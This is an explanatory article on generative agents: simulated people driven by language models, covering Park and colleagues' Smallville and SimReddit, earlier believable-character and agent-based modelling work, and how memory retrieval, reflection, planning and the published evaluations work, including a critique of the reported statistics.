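# Generative agents: from simulated daily life to simulated social media

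## What a generative agent is and what came before it

A generative agent is a simulated person whose actions and speech come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Researchers put these agents in a simulated setting, such as a small town or a social network, and watch what they do over simulated hours or days. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea with Smallville, a town of 25 agents. In one scene, an agent named Isabella Rodriguez is making breakfast when a user types a command that changes her stove from "turned on" to "burning". At the next step of the simulation, Isabella turns off the stove and makes her breakfast again.

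No programmer had written a rule for burning stoves. Isabella's reaction came from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A person or another program gives the model some text, called a prompt, and the model continues or answers it. Here the software assembled a prompt from a description of Isabella, some of her memories and the new fact about the stove. The model returned a sentence about what she does next, and the game engine turned that sentence into movement on a map. The model could produce a sensible reaction because its training text includes many examples of people dealing with kitchen accidents.

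The model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so anything Isabella is supposed to know has to be in the prompt. A prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, and the record of a few days of simulated life was too long for the 2023 model. Later models accept far longer prompts, but length was not the only problem. Park and colleagues also found that a complete record can distract the model from what matters at the moment.

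So the software has to pick out a few memories, and for this it commonly uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meaning have similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. If a student agent is talking about a chemistry test, her memories of the teacher should score high and her memories of breakfast low.

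Most generative agents share a few modules. The profile is a description that gives the agent its identity, traits, tastes and relationships. Memory stores what has happened to the agent and supplies the relevant pieces later. Reflection draws general conclusions from several memories, for example that a neighbour is passionate about research, and stores them as new memories. Planning writes a schedule of future actions. *From Individual to Society*, a survey of the field by Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024), describes largely the same design but classifies its parts differently. It counts reflection as a memory operation and adds an action module, which turns all of this into something the agent does.

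Park and colleagues describe their agents with words like "notice" and "decide." In a footnote, they say that these words are shorthand and compare the agents to animated Disney characters, which seem alive but have no agency of their own.

### Believable characters

The comparison with Disney goes back at least to the early 1990s, when the Oz project set out to build interactive dramas with simulated characters. *Believable Agents*, an overview of this early work, quotes Bates, one of the project's researchers, who wanted agents that give "the illusion of life". Believability in this sense is the audience's judgement, which leaves open whether real people behave that way. Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches measured human behaviour. Much of the argument over generative agents is about the gap between believability and fidelity.

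The best-known believable characters live in The Sims, the household game whose look Smallville imitates. The game puts most of the intelligence into the household objects. Grand Text Auto (2008) describes an oven that carries the entry "Hunger: 5", which is how much it relieves hunger, and "advertises" this to nearby Sims. A hungry Sim goes to the oven and a tired one to the bed. Will Wright, the game's designer, took the scheme from his earlier ant simulation, where ants followed pheromone markers. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, the first version ran the household better than most players did, so the studio made each Sim choose at random among its top priorities.

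Sims cannot plan ahead. David Graham, lead AI programmer for the original release of The Sims 4, explains in PC Gamer's *'Sims don't plan anything' says former Sims 4 developer* that a Sim only works out the next thing it wants. It will not go to bed early so that it can exercise before work. This was partly a design choice. Graham tried to add planning, but the studio refused, and he now agrees with that decision. A player who sees a Sim go to bed before it is tired will suspect a bug, and a household that runs itself leaves the player with little to do.

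The need to write everything by hand is a harder limit. The Sims has kitchen fires only because its makers put them in. As Park and colleagues point out, nobody can script every situation that might arise in an open world, and scripted characters cannot carry out a procedure missing from their script. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score, removed the need for scripts and produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2. But it needs a score to optimise, such as wins in a game, and an ordinary morning in a small town doesn't have one.

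Cognitive architectures took a different approach, building the general machinery of a mind first and adding knowledge afterwards. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is among the oldest. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a working memory that holds the agent's goals and current situation, and if-then rules that fire whenever they match its contents. Some rules propose actions, others evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the selected action. A robot might have a rule that proposes moving forward while the path is clear. When an obstacle comes within range, the rule no longer matches and the proposal disappears. Soar also had long-term memory for skills, facts and past episodes before generative agents appeared, and these stores have held millions of items.

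Researchers used Soar to run opponents in the shooting game Quake and pilots in air-combat training. Park and colleagues object that such agents could act only through procedures written by hand. This is a little harsh, since Soar agents can learn new rules, and one called Rosie learns whole tasks from instructions in restricted English. But Laird's own assessment, after 40 years of work on Soar, broadly supports the objection. He grades the system on fifteen capabilities and gives eight a "yes", five a "partial", and two, a sense of self and common-sense knowledge, a "no". Rosie cannot process unrestricted language and needs close human guidance to get far. A language model has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it has a great deal of everyday knowledge and uses language fluently but has no record of its own past. Generative agents can be seen as an attempt to combine the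 two kinds of system.

### Societies built from simple rules

Social scientists simulated people for a different reason. They wanted to know how individual choices produce group behavior. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals each follow their own rules, and the researcher observes what the group does as a result, which nobody programs directly. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s.

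Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, starts with an experiment that can be done on paper. He laid out 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line in random order. A symbol counts as content if at least four of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of its own kind. A discontented symbol moves to a place where this condition holds. An even mixture would satisfy every symbol, but the moves produce much more separation than any symbol requires. According to Hayes (2013), families who would be happy in a 50–50 neighbourhood end up in enclaves where about 80 per cent of their neighbours are of the same race. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they form together.

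Schelling's model is powerful because it leaves so much out. He noted that its units were "items or counters" and not people. Larooij and Törnberg criticise the model for ignoring structural racism. It does ignore it, but Schelling said openly that he was setting aside organised discrimination and economic inequality, and he conceded that his own subject might rank only third, behind them.

Their broader criticism is harder to answer. Agent-based models are supposed to contain intelligent agents that adapt and learn from the past, but in practice the agents mostly follow a few if-then statements and rarely use beliefs, memories or earlier dealings with others. Modellers often chose the rules because they seemed sensible. Since several different rules can generate the same group pattern, a realistic-looking result does not show that the modeller picked the right one. Agent-based modelling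 grew quickly in the 1990s and stalled after 2010, when plentiful digital data led journals to ask for tests against the real world that many models could not pass.

Joon Sung Park, the lead author of *Generative Agents*, has presented his agents as a way to revive this tradition. Schelling "had to reduce a lot of the complexity of human behavior", he said in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), and a language model could restore some of it. But nobody can fully trace why a language model produced a given sentence, the way anyone can see why one of Schelling's zeros moved. Larooij and Törnberg expect this to make the old problem of validation worse.

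### Social Simulacra: a forum full of invented members

Park's group simulated social media before it simulated daily life. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimReddit, a tool for designers of online communities. Designers can test a new community with a few friends, but friends seldom troll one another, and many problems appear only once many people join. SimReddit imitated Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. The designer of a new subreddit entered its purpose, its rules and about ten example members, each described only by a name and a short phrase such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". SimReddit returned a forum page of invented posts and replies.

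The software used a 2020 version of GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received and had not been trained to follow instructions. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park called the model "very janky" and recalled that his team needed odd tricks to make it work. They split the job into three steps. First, the software gave GPT-3 the list of ten members and had it add similar ones until there were a thousand.

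The software then used GPT-3 to write the opening posts. For each one, the software wrote a short passage that introduced a member, described the forum's rules as that member's habits, and said that the member had posted the following headline. The passage ended with an opening tag in HTML, the markup language of web pages. GPT-3 had seen a lot of markup in training, so it supplied a headline and then the closing tag, and the software stopped it there.

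Replies came from a similar prompt that also contained the thread so far. The software added another reply with a probability of around 65 per cent, which varied from thread to thread, and stopped after about eight replies. Half the time the reply came from a new member, and otherwise from someone already in the conversation.

The designer's wording changed the results. With no rules, a member described as "a bully and a troll" called impressionist painters "melancholic idiots". Once the designer added the rule "be kind", the same member said he did not much like them but could see why others might. The designer could also add a troll or a moderator to an existing thread and regenerate what followed, as many times as they liked.

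To test whether the threads looked real, Park and colleagues picked 50 subreddits that had opened on or after GPT-3's release date, so that the model could not have memorised them. They gave SimReddit each subreddit's stated purpose and rules. Participants browsed about 20 posts from the actual subreddit, then saw one real and one synthetic conversation and had to say which was real. Each made 100 comparisons. The 200 participants formed four groups of 50, which differed only in where the synthetic conversations came from. Two of the groups made up an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed.

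| Source of the synthetic conversation | Share of pairs judged wrongly |
|---|---|
| SimReddit, complete | 41% |
| SimReddit without member descriptions | 33–34% |
| Paid crowdworkers writing as forum members | 32% |
| SimReddit without the forum's purpose and rules | 21% |
| Pure guessing, for comparison | 50% |

People could still tell the difference with the complete system, but they were right only 59 per cent of the time. Describing the forum to the model mattered more than describing its members. The win over human writers is less impressive than it sounds because the crowdworkers were strangers to the topic and spent about ten minutes adding lines to a shared document. The test also measures only the believability of short stretches of text, with at most five replies in each real conversation. Nobody checked whether the real subreddits had as many trolls as the simulated ones, or whether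 their members argued about the same things.

Park and colleagues offered the tool only as an aid to imagination, and tried it on 16 people with experience of designing or moderating online communities. All but one revised their designs after seeing the output. One, who was planning a forum for events in Pittsburgh, saw simulated members looking for company on sightseeing trips and liked the idea. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, saw a post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised the need to watch for propaganda. Fifteen of the 16 also spotted things that real users would be unlikely to write. Designers may still become complacent about problems that the simulation does not show.

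SimReddit had no likes, shares or recommender system, features that later systems made central. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts or items each user sees, so on a large platform it largely determines who encounters whom. In SimReddit, each thread was independent, and the program assigned members to it.

The members also had no memory of other threads. Each prompt contained only the current thread and one line about the speaker, so a member who mentioned a failed exam in one thread would know nothing of it in the next. Even within a thread, GPT-3's limit of roughly 8,000 characters sometimes forced the software to drop the earliest posts. This matters little to a designer skimming sample conversations for trouble, but it rules out anything that develops over time, such as a friendship, a grudge or a rumour that one person hears and later passes on. In Smallville, John Lin chats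 with his son Eddy over breakfast about a music composition, and when John's wife asks after Eddy a little later, John can tell her about it. To make this possible, the system must store the first conversation, find it again among everything else John has seen that morning, and include something from it in the prompt for the second.

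## Smallville: how the agents remember, reflect and plan

All 25 agents in Smallville run on the same language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 already existed, but access was by invitation only. John Lin differs from his son Eddy, and from himself a day earlier, only because the software puts different text into the prompt.

Most of what was new in Smallville is in the code around the model. This code builds the prompts, processes the answers and decides when to call the model again. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call it the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

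### From a paragraph to ten memories

An agent begins as a one-paragraph description, which Park and colleagues wrote by hand. In his paragraph, John is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and looks for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medicine. His wife, Mei, is a college professor, and his son, Eddy, studies music theory. John knows his neighbour Yuriko Yamamoto well but has never met Tamara Taylor or Carmen Ortiz, and he likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno.

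The software splits this paragraph at the semicolons into ten pieces and stores each as a separate memory. Nearly every piece is a full statement that names John, so it makes sense on its own. When Tom comes into the pharmacy, the software can retrieve the line about local politics without those about the neighbours.

Some of the ten pieces are opinions. John starts the simulation thinking that Sam Moore, an elderly neighbour, is "a kind and nice man". If he later speaks well of Sam's campaign for mayor, that may be partly because a researcher wrote this opinion for him in advance.

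The profile memories compete with everything the agent experiences afterwards, so their influence can fade. Most prompts open with a short description of the agent, which the software composes from the agent's memories. According to *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023), the software searches those memories for the agent's core characteristics, current daily occupation, and feeling about recent progress in life. The model summarises what each search finds, and the software joins the three summaries. Eddy's description therefore mixes lasting facts, such as his age and his friendly nature, with the news that he is excited about a new composition and wants to spend more hours on it.

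### The memory stream

Everything else an agent knows goes into its memory stream, a list in plain English. Each entry has a text, the time it was created and the time the software last retrieved it. The simplest entries are observations, meaning events the agent perceives directly. They cover the agent's own actions, those of others nearby and the state of objects. Isabella, who works at Hobbs Cafe, might observe that she is setting out pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty.

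Most of what an agent's memory stream records is trivial. In *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for Stanford students, Park (2024) shows part of Isabella's stream from 10:48 p.m. It lists that Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty, and Giorgio is playing the piano. The entry about the piano appears three times.

The stream is written in plain English, so a language model can read any entry directly, but ordinary code, such as Soar's rules, cannot do much with a sentence. To find out whether two entries concern the same party, the software has to compare embeddings or ask the model.

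Park and colleagues tried two ways of fitting an agent's long record into a prompt, using the question of what Isabella is passionate about these days. From a summary of everything she had experienced, the model produced an answer about collaborating on events and keeping a cafe clean and organised. Such a summary gives a lot of space to whatever happens most often, which in a cafe is cleaning. When the software instead selected a few relevant memories, Isabella spoke of making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party.

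### Choosing which memories to use

Selection starts from a query, a short text that represents the agent's present situation, such as a question someone has just asked it or a description of what it sees. The software then scores every memory in the stream on three things.

Recency depends on *h*, the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory:

recency = 0.995ʰ

A memory's recency score falls by half a per cent an hour, or about 11 per cent a day, and takes nearly six days to halve. Each retrieval resets the score, so an agent can more easily retrieve what it has just been thinking about than a memory that nothing has brought up for days.

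Each memory has an importance score, which distinguishes significant events, such as a break-up, from routine ones, such as eating breakfast. When a memory enters the stream, the software prompts the language model to rate it from 1 (mundane, such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (extremely poignant, such as a college acceptance). The model gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The software rates each memory only once, when it is created, so a remark that gets a low rating keeps it even if the remark turns out to matter the next day.

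Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. Of the three scores, only relevance depends on what the agent is dealing with now.

These numbers have different ranges, so the software stretches each of them to run from 0 to 1 across all the memories:

rescaled *x* = (*x* − lowest *x*) / (highest *x* − lowest *x*)

The final score is a weighted sum. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, which makes it a plain sum:

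score = rescaled recency + rescaled importance + rescaled relevance

The best-scoring memories go into the prompt, as many as fit.

As an invented example of the formula, suppose Isabella is working out what still needs doing for her party, and her stream holds only three memories, none of them retrieved since they were created. Each cell gives the raw value followed by the rescaled value.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
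|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping the counter, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria offering to help decorate, 6 hours ago | 0.970 → 0.77 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 2.36 |
| Deciding to hold the party, 24 hours ago | 0.887 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |

Maria's offer ranks first because of the rescaling, although the decision to hold the party is both more important and more relevant. The raw recency scores of the newest and oldest memories differ by only 0.11, but rescaling stretches that gap to a full point, the same as the gap between the least and most important memories. If the software instead divided importance by ten and added up the raw scores, the decision to hold the party would rank first, with 2.49 against 2.32 for Maria's offer.

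The decay rate therefore matters less than it seems to. Whatever the rate, the newest memory gets 1 and the oldest gets 0, so the rate only shifts the ones in between. Replacing 0.995 with 0.99 would double the speed of forgetting but move Maria's offer only from 0.77 to 0.76. Park and colleagues ran Smallville for two game days. Raw recency never drops below about 0.79 in that time, but the formula still gives the oldest memory a 0.

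A memory's score also depends on the other memories in the stream. Suppose the example had a fourth memory, unrelated to the party and 48 hours old, with importance 2 and relevance 0.20. It would score zero, but because it would be the oldest, it would raise the recency score of the decision to hold the party from 0 to 0.48. The decision would then outrank Maria's offer, 2.48 to 2.47. In practice this often makes no difference, because a prompt has room for many memories and both would be included. It matters near the cut-off, where a small change in score can decide which memory gets into the prompt.

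Mesa-LLM, a toolkit for simulations with language models, mirrors the rescaling routine in Park and colleagues' published code (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). If all memories have the same raw value for a component, the formula would divide by zero, so the routine gives each memory 0.5 and the other components determine the ranking. Mesa-LLM does not yet include relevance and adds up only importance and recency, so an agent using this version recalls the same memories whatever it is asked.

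Park and colleagues say that many other retrieval functions are possible and that these three components work well together. They report no comparison of different weights, and their tests switched off whole types of memory, such as reflections, without changing the formula. Most retrieval-based memories for AI agents still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

Some later users change the weights. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the formula for agents that write software, giving recency a weight of 0.5, importance 2 and relevance 3. With those weights, Isabella's decision to hold the party would outrank Maria's offer, 5.0 to about 4.5. The change makes sense for a programmer, who needs the right file more than the latest one, but the study found no clear benefit. On eight coding tasks, the agents repeated their own steps about as often as agents that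 dropped the oldest material first. Eight tasks are too few to establish whether the new weights help, and results from coding may not apply to simulated town life.

In the same study, the agents called the model 198 times to do the eight tasks and another 285 times to rate the importance of memories. Smallville's agents also have to rate every memory, even a trivial observation such as the empty chair.

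### Reflection

Retrieval can only return what is in the stream, and a stream of observations contains no conclusions. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with Klaus Mueller, a student writing a research paper on gentrification. When a user asks Klaus which person he knows he would choose to spend an hour with, and he has only observations to draw on, he picks Wolfgang, who lives near him in the college dorm. He does so because Wolfgang appears in more of his memories than anyone else, although the two only pass each other, often, in the corridor.

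A better answer requires concluding that Klaus is passionate about research and that Maria Lopez also works hard at research, though in another field. No single observation contains either conclusion. Park and colleagues have the model record such conclusions as a second type of memory, which they call a reflection.

An agent reflects when the importance ratings of the latest events it has perceived add up to more than 150. That takes 19 events rated 8, or 76 events rated 2. An agent therefore reflects more often on a dramatic day than on a day of routine chores. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day.

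To find a topic, the software first gives the model the 100 most recent entries in the stream, whatever their scores, and requests the three most salient high-level questions that these entries can answer. For Klaus, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

The software then uses each question as a retrieval query, which can bring back memories from well before the latest hundred, including earlier reflections. It numbers the retrieved statements and instructs the model to infer five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it. In one case, the model inferred that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 as evidence. The software stores the insight in the stream with links to those four memories.

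Reflections can serve as evidence for further reflections, so they form what Park and colleagues call trees. The bottom level holds observations, such as Klaus reading a book on gentrification or talking to a librarian about his project. The levels above hold modest generalisations, for example that he enjoys the reading. The top of Klaus's tree is the idea that he is highly dedicated to his research. When the user again asks Klaus whom he would spend an hour with, he can now retrieve statements about shared interests, and he chooses Maria.

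Reflection also makes up for a weakness of the importance rating. A dozen visits to the library may each be rated only 2, so the agent would retrieve higher-rated memories instead. The conclusion it draws from those visits is a new memory with its own rating and creation time, so it can be retrieved when the separate visits would not be.

The citations let a researcher trace an odd belief back to its source, but no step in the procedure checks that the cited statements support the insight. Once a false conclusion is in the stream, it can be retrieved in the same way as a true observation, and later reflections can build on it. Park's lecture slides note that the retrieved material can also include plans, so an agent could draw a conclusion about itself from something it only meant to do.

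### Planning the day

Memories and reflections help an agent respond sensibly at a given moment, but its actions over a day can still fail to make sense together. When Park and colleagues gave the model Klaus's background and the time and had it choose what he should do next, Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each choice is reasonable alone, since a student might well be having lunch at any of those times, but such a prompt doesn't include the fact that Klaus has already eaten.

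In The Sims, a hunger level that falls after a meal keeps characters from eating again too soon. Smallville uses plans instead. Each plan entry has a place, a starting time and a duration. For example, Klaus plans to read and take notes for his paper at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes from 9 a.m. With a plan for the afternoon, he eats at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works in the library at 1:00 and walks in the park at 3:00.

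The model writes the plan from the top down. To get a first draft, the software prompts it with the agent's summary description and a summary of the previous day. Park and colleagues do not explain how the software produces the second summary, but Feng and colleagues assume that it searches the agent's memory for the previous day's plan. Eddy's prompt includes a summary of Tuesday, when he finished his morning routine at 7 a.m. and got ready for bed at around 10 p.m. It then gives Wednesday's date, introduces his plan "in broad strokes" and ends with the number 1. The model fills in the rest, much as GPT-3 completed the half-finished web pages in SimReddit.

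The draft divides the day into five to eight chunks. Eddy gets up at 8:00, goes to classes at 10:00, works on his composition from 1:00 to 5:00, has dinner at 5:30, and finishes his assignments before going to bed by 11:00.

A plan to compose for four hours is too coarse for an animated character, who would sit motionless at a desk all afternoon, so the software has the model split each chunk into hours. Eddy brainstorms ideas at 1:00, and at 4:00 he takes a break before polishing what he has written. The model then splits the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The break becomes a light snack at 4:00, a short walk around his workspace at 4:05 and some tidying up at 4:50.

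At that level of detail, a waking day of 16 hours contains between 64 and 192 actions. The model writes the broad outline first and then fills in the actions, which keeps them consistent because the plan already includes an afternoon of composing when the model adds a snack at 4:00. But this also sets the outline before Eddy has met anyone, based on what the model has learned about a typical student's day.

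The software stores the plans in the memory stream and can retrieve them along with observations and reflections. In an example from Park's lecture, someone asks Isabella what she is excited about. The software retrieves a plan to decorate the cafe that afternoon, an observation that she is heading out to buy supplies, and a reflection that she enjoys making people feel welcome. The model can use these memories to write an answer that mentions what she is about to do.

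### When something interrupts the plan

An agent's morning plan cannot account for unexpected events, such as a stove catching fire. At every time step, each agent perceives its surroundings, and the software stores the new observations. The software then has the model decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. For example, an artist standing at an easel will perceive the easel, but this is unlikely to change the artist's plan.

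Park and colleagues describe a case that does lead to a reaction. At 4:56 p.m., John is home early from work and sees Eddy taking a short walk. The software assembles a prompt with John's summary description, the time, what John is doing and what he has seen. It adds background from John's memory, which it retrieves with two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and the other the observation itself. The model condenses the results into a few sentences: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for class, and he likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music.

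The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. The model's reply is that he could ask Eddy about the composition. The software then discards the rest of John's plan and has the model write a new one from 4:56 on.

The model uses the background it receives to decide whether an event is worth a reaction, without a numerical threshold or list of events. Its decision can only be as good as that background. If retrieval had missed the memory about the composition, John would have seen only his son walking and might well have gone back to what he was doing.

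Users can also interrupt a plan. A user can talk to an agent while playing a role, such as a news reporter asking about the election. For more control, the user can speak as the agent's "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as an instruction. When a user told John this way that he was going to run against Sam Moore, John decided to run and told his wife and son. A user can also steer a character around the town, and the other agents treat it like anyone else and form memories of it.

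### Conversation

Once John has decided to speak to Eddy, the software reuses most of the previous prompt, adds that John is asking Eddy about his project, and has the model write what John says. John's opening line is "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?"

Eddy may or may not react to John's remark, as with any other event. The software searches his stream for his relationship with John and for anything related to the remark. It finds that John is Eddy's father, is caring and knows about the composition. If Eddy decides to answer, the model writes his reply from this material and the conversation so far. Eddy tells his father that the composition is going well and that walking in the garden clears his head. The two take turns this way until one decides to stop.

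Every line of dialogue requires a fresh search of the speaker's memory, a summary of the results and a call to the language model to write the words. The advantage is that each agent speaks only from its own memory stream. The software never gives Eddy's memories to John, so John can learn something from Eddy only by hearing or seeing it. This separation lets news travel through the town from one agent to the next, as when John told Mei about Eddy's composition.

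Each prompt includes the whole conversation up to that point, so long conversations produce long prompts. Feng and colleagues propose replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary.

### Places and objects

The model's output is a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", which a game engine cannot execute directly. One call to the model turns the sentence into a few emojis, which appear over the character's head so viewers can follow the action from above. Working out where Isabella should go takes more work.

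Smallville's map is also represented as a tree, in which each place contains the places or objects on the branches below it. The whole town is at the root, followed by houses, shops and the cafe, then their rooms, and finally the objects in them. The software can turn any part of this tree into English. For example, a stove listed under a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen."

Every agent has its own copy of part of the tree. At the start, the copy covers the agent's home, its workplace and the shops it usually visits, and it grows as the agent walks into new areas. The copy can go out of date. If someone empties the refrigerator at Hobbs Cafe after John has left, his tree still shows it as he last saw it until he comes back.

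To choose where an action happens, the software goes down the tree one level at a time. When Eddy plans a short walk around his workspace, the software tells the model that he is at the desk in his bedroom. It lists the rooms of the Lin family's house and the other areas he knows, including Johnson Park and the Rose and Crown Pub. It also tells the model to stay in the current area if the activity is possible there. The model picks the house. The software then lists the parts of the house, and the model picks the garden. When no smaller places remain, a standard game path-finding program moves Eddy's figure there.

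Choosing level by level keeps each prompt short and ensures that Eddy goes somewhere that exists on the map. Smallville keeps this map separate from the agent's other memories, but some later systems don't. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of how people travel around a city, stores information about places and times directly in long-term memory.

Agents' actions also change objects. When Isabella makes an espresso for a customer, the software prompts the model for the effect on the coffee machine, and the machine's state changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Because a state is just a phrase, the model can generate a new one when needed, and so can a user, as with Isabella's burning stove.

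A server keeps one shared file of each agent's position, current action and the object it is using. At every time step, the server reads the agents' latest decisions, moves the figures and updates the objects. It then sends each agent a description of the agents and objects within a fixed visual range. If Maria is sitting in the cafe while Isabella makes espresso, the software adds an entry about the coffee machine to Maria's memory stream and has the model rate the entry's importance from 1 to 10.

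## Smallville: what the two-day run and the tests showed

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days without intervening. At the start, only Sam Moore knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe. When the researchers questioned all 25 agents at the end, eight knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. For every agent that said it knew, the researchers searched its memory stream and found the conversation in which it had heard the news.

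The agents also got to know one another. Before and after the run, the researchers asked each agent whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a pair as acquainted if both said yes. They summarised the answers as network density, the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted:

density = 2*E* / (*V*(*V* − 1))

Here *V* is the number of agents and *E* the number of acquainted pairs. Twenty-five agents form 300 pairs, so the reported rise from 0.167 to 0.74 means that the number of acquainted pairs grew from about 50 to 222. Six of the 453 answers about acquaintances were hallucinated, meaning the agent's memory did not support them. However, the measure only requires agents to know of each other, so two who had introduced themselves once in the park would count as acquainted.

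A user had supplied only Isabella's wish to hold the party and Maria's crush on Klaus. Isabella spent the day before inviting people, gathering materials and decorating the cafe with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Five of the 12 invited agents turned up. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three had conflicts, including Rajiv Patel, a painter busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

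Those four cases probably reflect a weakness in the design. An invitation is stored as one sentence among many in the memory stream, and it affects the agent's day only if the software retrieves it when the model writes the plan. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of such simulations, points out that searching by similarity of meaning does not distinguish lasting commitments from other memories.

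The simulation took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in language model fees. Park and colleagues report these results from one run, which is too few to show how much the numbers vary. If Isabella had missed one talkative customer on the first morning, for example, the news might have reached six agents or 20.

### Interviewing the agents

In the more controlled test, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents using 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, they asked agents who was running for mayor and what they would do if their breakfast were burning. Four versions of each agent answered, based on its memories at the end of a two-day run. One version used the full design, and the other three were ablations, with some or all of the memory stream switched off.

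For each agent, the researchers also recruited a crowdworker, who watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memory stream and answered the questions in its voice. Then 100 evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memories. For one question from each category, they ranked the answers from the five sources from most to least believable.

Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rate players from their game results. The table's last column is a rough translation of those ratings, explained below.

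| Source of the answers | Rating | How often the full design should rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 93% |

Each type of memory improved the ratings. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. The crowdworkers are a weak standard, as they were in the SimReddit test. The researchers replaced four of the 25 sets of crowdworkers' answers because the answers were incoherent or out of character. They say the comparison checks only for basic competence.

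Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom of the table as "eight standard deviations", from an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 8.16. This number is hard to defend. Cohen's *d* normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread among individuals, but TrueSkill's standard deviations (0.72 for the full design and 0.70 for the agents without memory) measure the uncertainty in each rating, which shrinks as more evaluators take part. With four times as many evaluators, the standard deviations would roughly halve and the effect size would double, even if the answers stayed the same.

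The arithmetic does not work out either. The usual pooled formula gives

*d* = (29.89 − 21.21) / √((0.72² + 0.70²) / 2) ≈ 12.2

The chance that one version outranks another is easier to interpret. TrueSkill assumes that each performance varies around the player's true skill, with a standard deviation β that is 25/6 by default. The chance that version 1 beats version 2 is then

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

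where μ is a rating, σ its uncertainty and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The five ratings average about 25, TrueSkill's default starting value, so Park and colleagues probably used the default settings. On that assumption, the full design would outrank the agents without memory about 93 per cent of the time, and the agents without reflections about 69 per cent of the time. The first is a large effect and the second a moderate one.

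The ablation is also narrow, because it removed access to memories only during the interviews. All four versions answered from memories gathered under the full architecture, so an agent "without planning" had still followed plans for two days. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, and they argue that it makes their estimate conservative. That is plausible, since an agent with no plans during the simulation might have done worse, for example by eating lunch three times. But the study did not simulate agents with any kind of memory removed, so the test measured only what each kind adds to an interview.

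The questions also favoured the full design. A fifth of them asked about plans and another fifth called for reflection, so an agent without memories of either kind was bound to struggle. When the researchers asked Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, the version of her without reflections did not know what he liked, despite many conversations with him. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

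### Forgetting, embellishing and agreeing

The full design made mistakes too. Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno said he was not sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The software had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it.

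Agents seldom invented whole events, but they did invent details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for office, then claimed that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. That detail came from the language model's general knowledge of the economist with the same name, although Yuriko should have known Adam Smith only as her neighbour.

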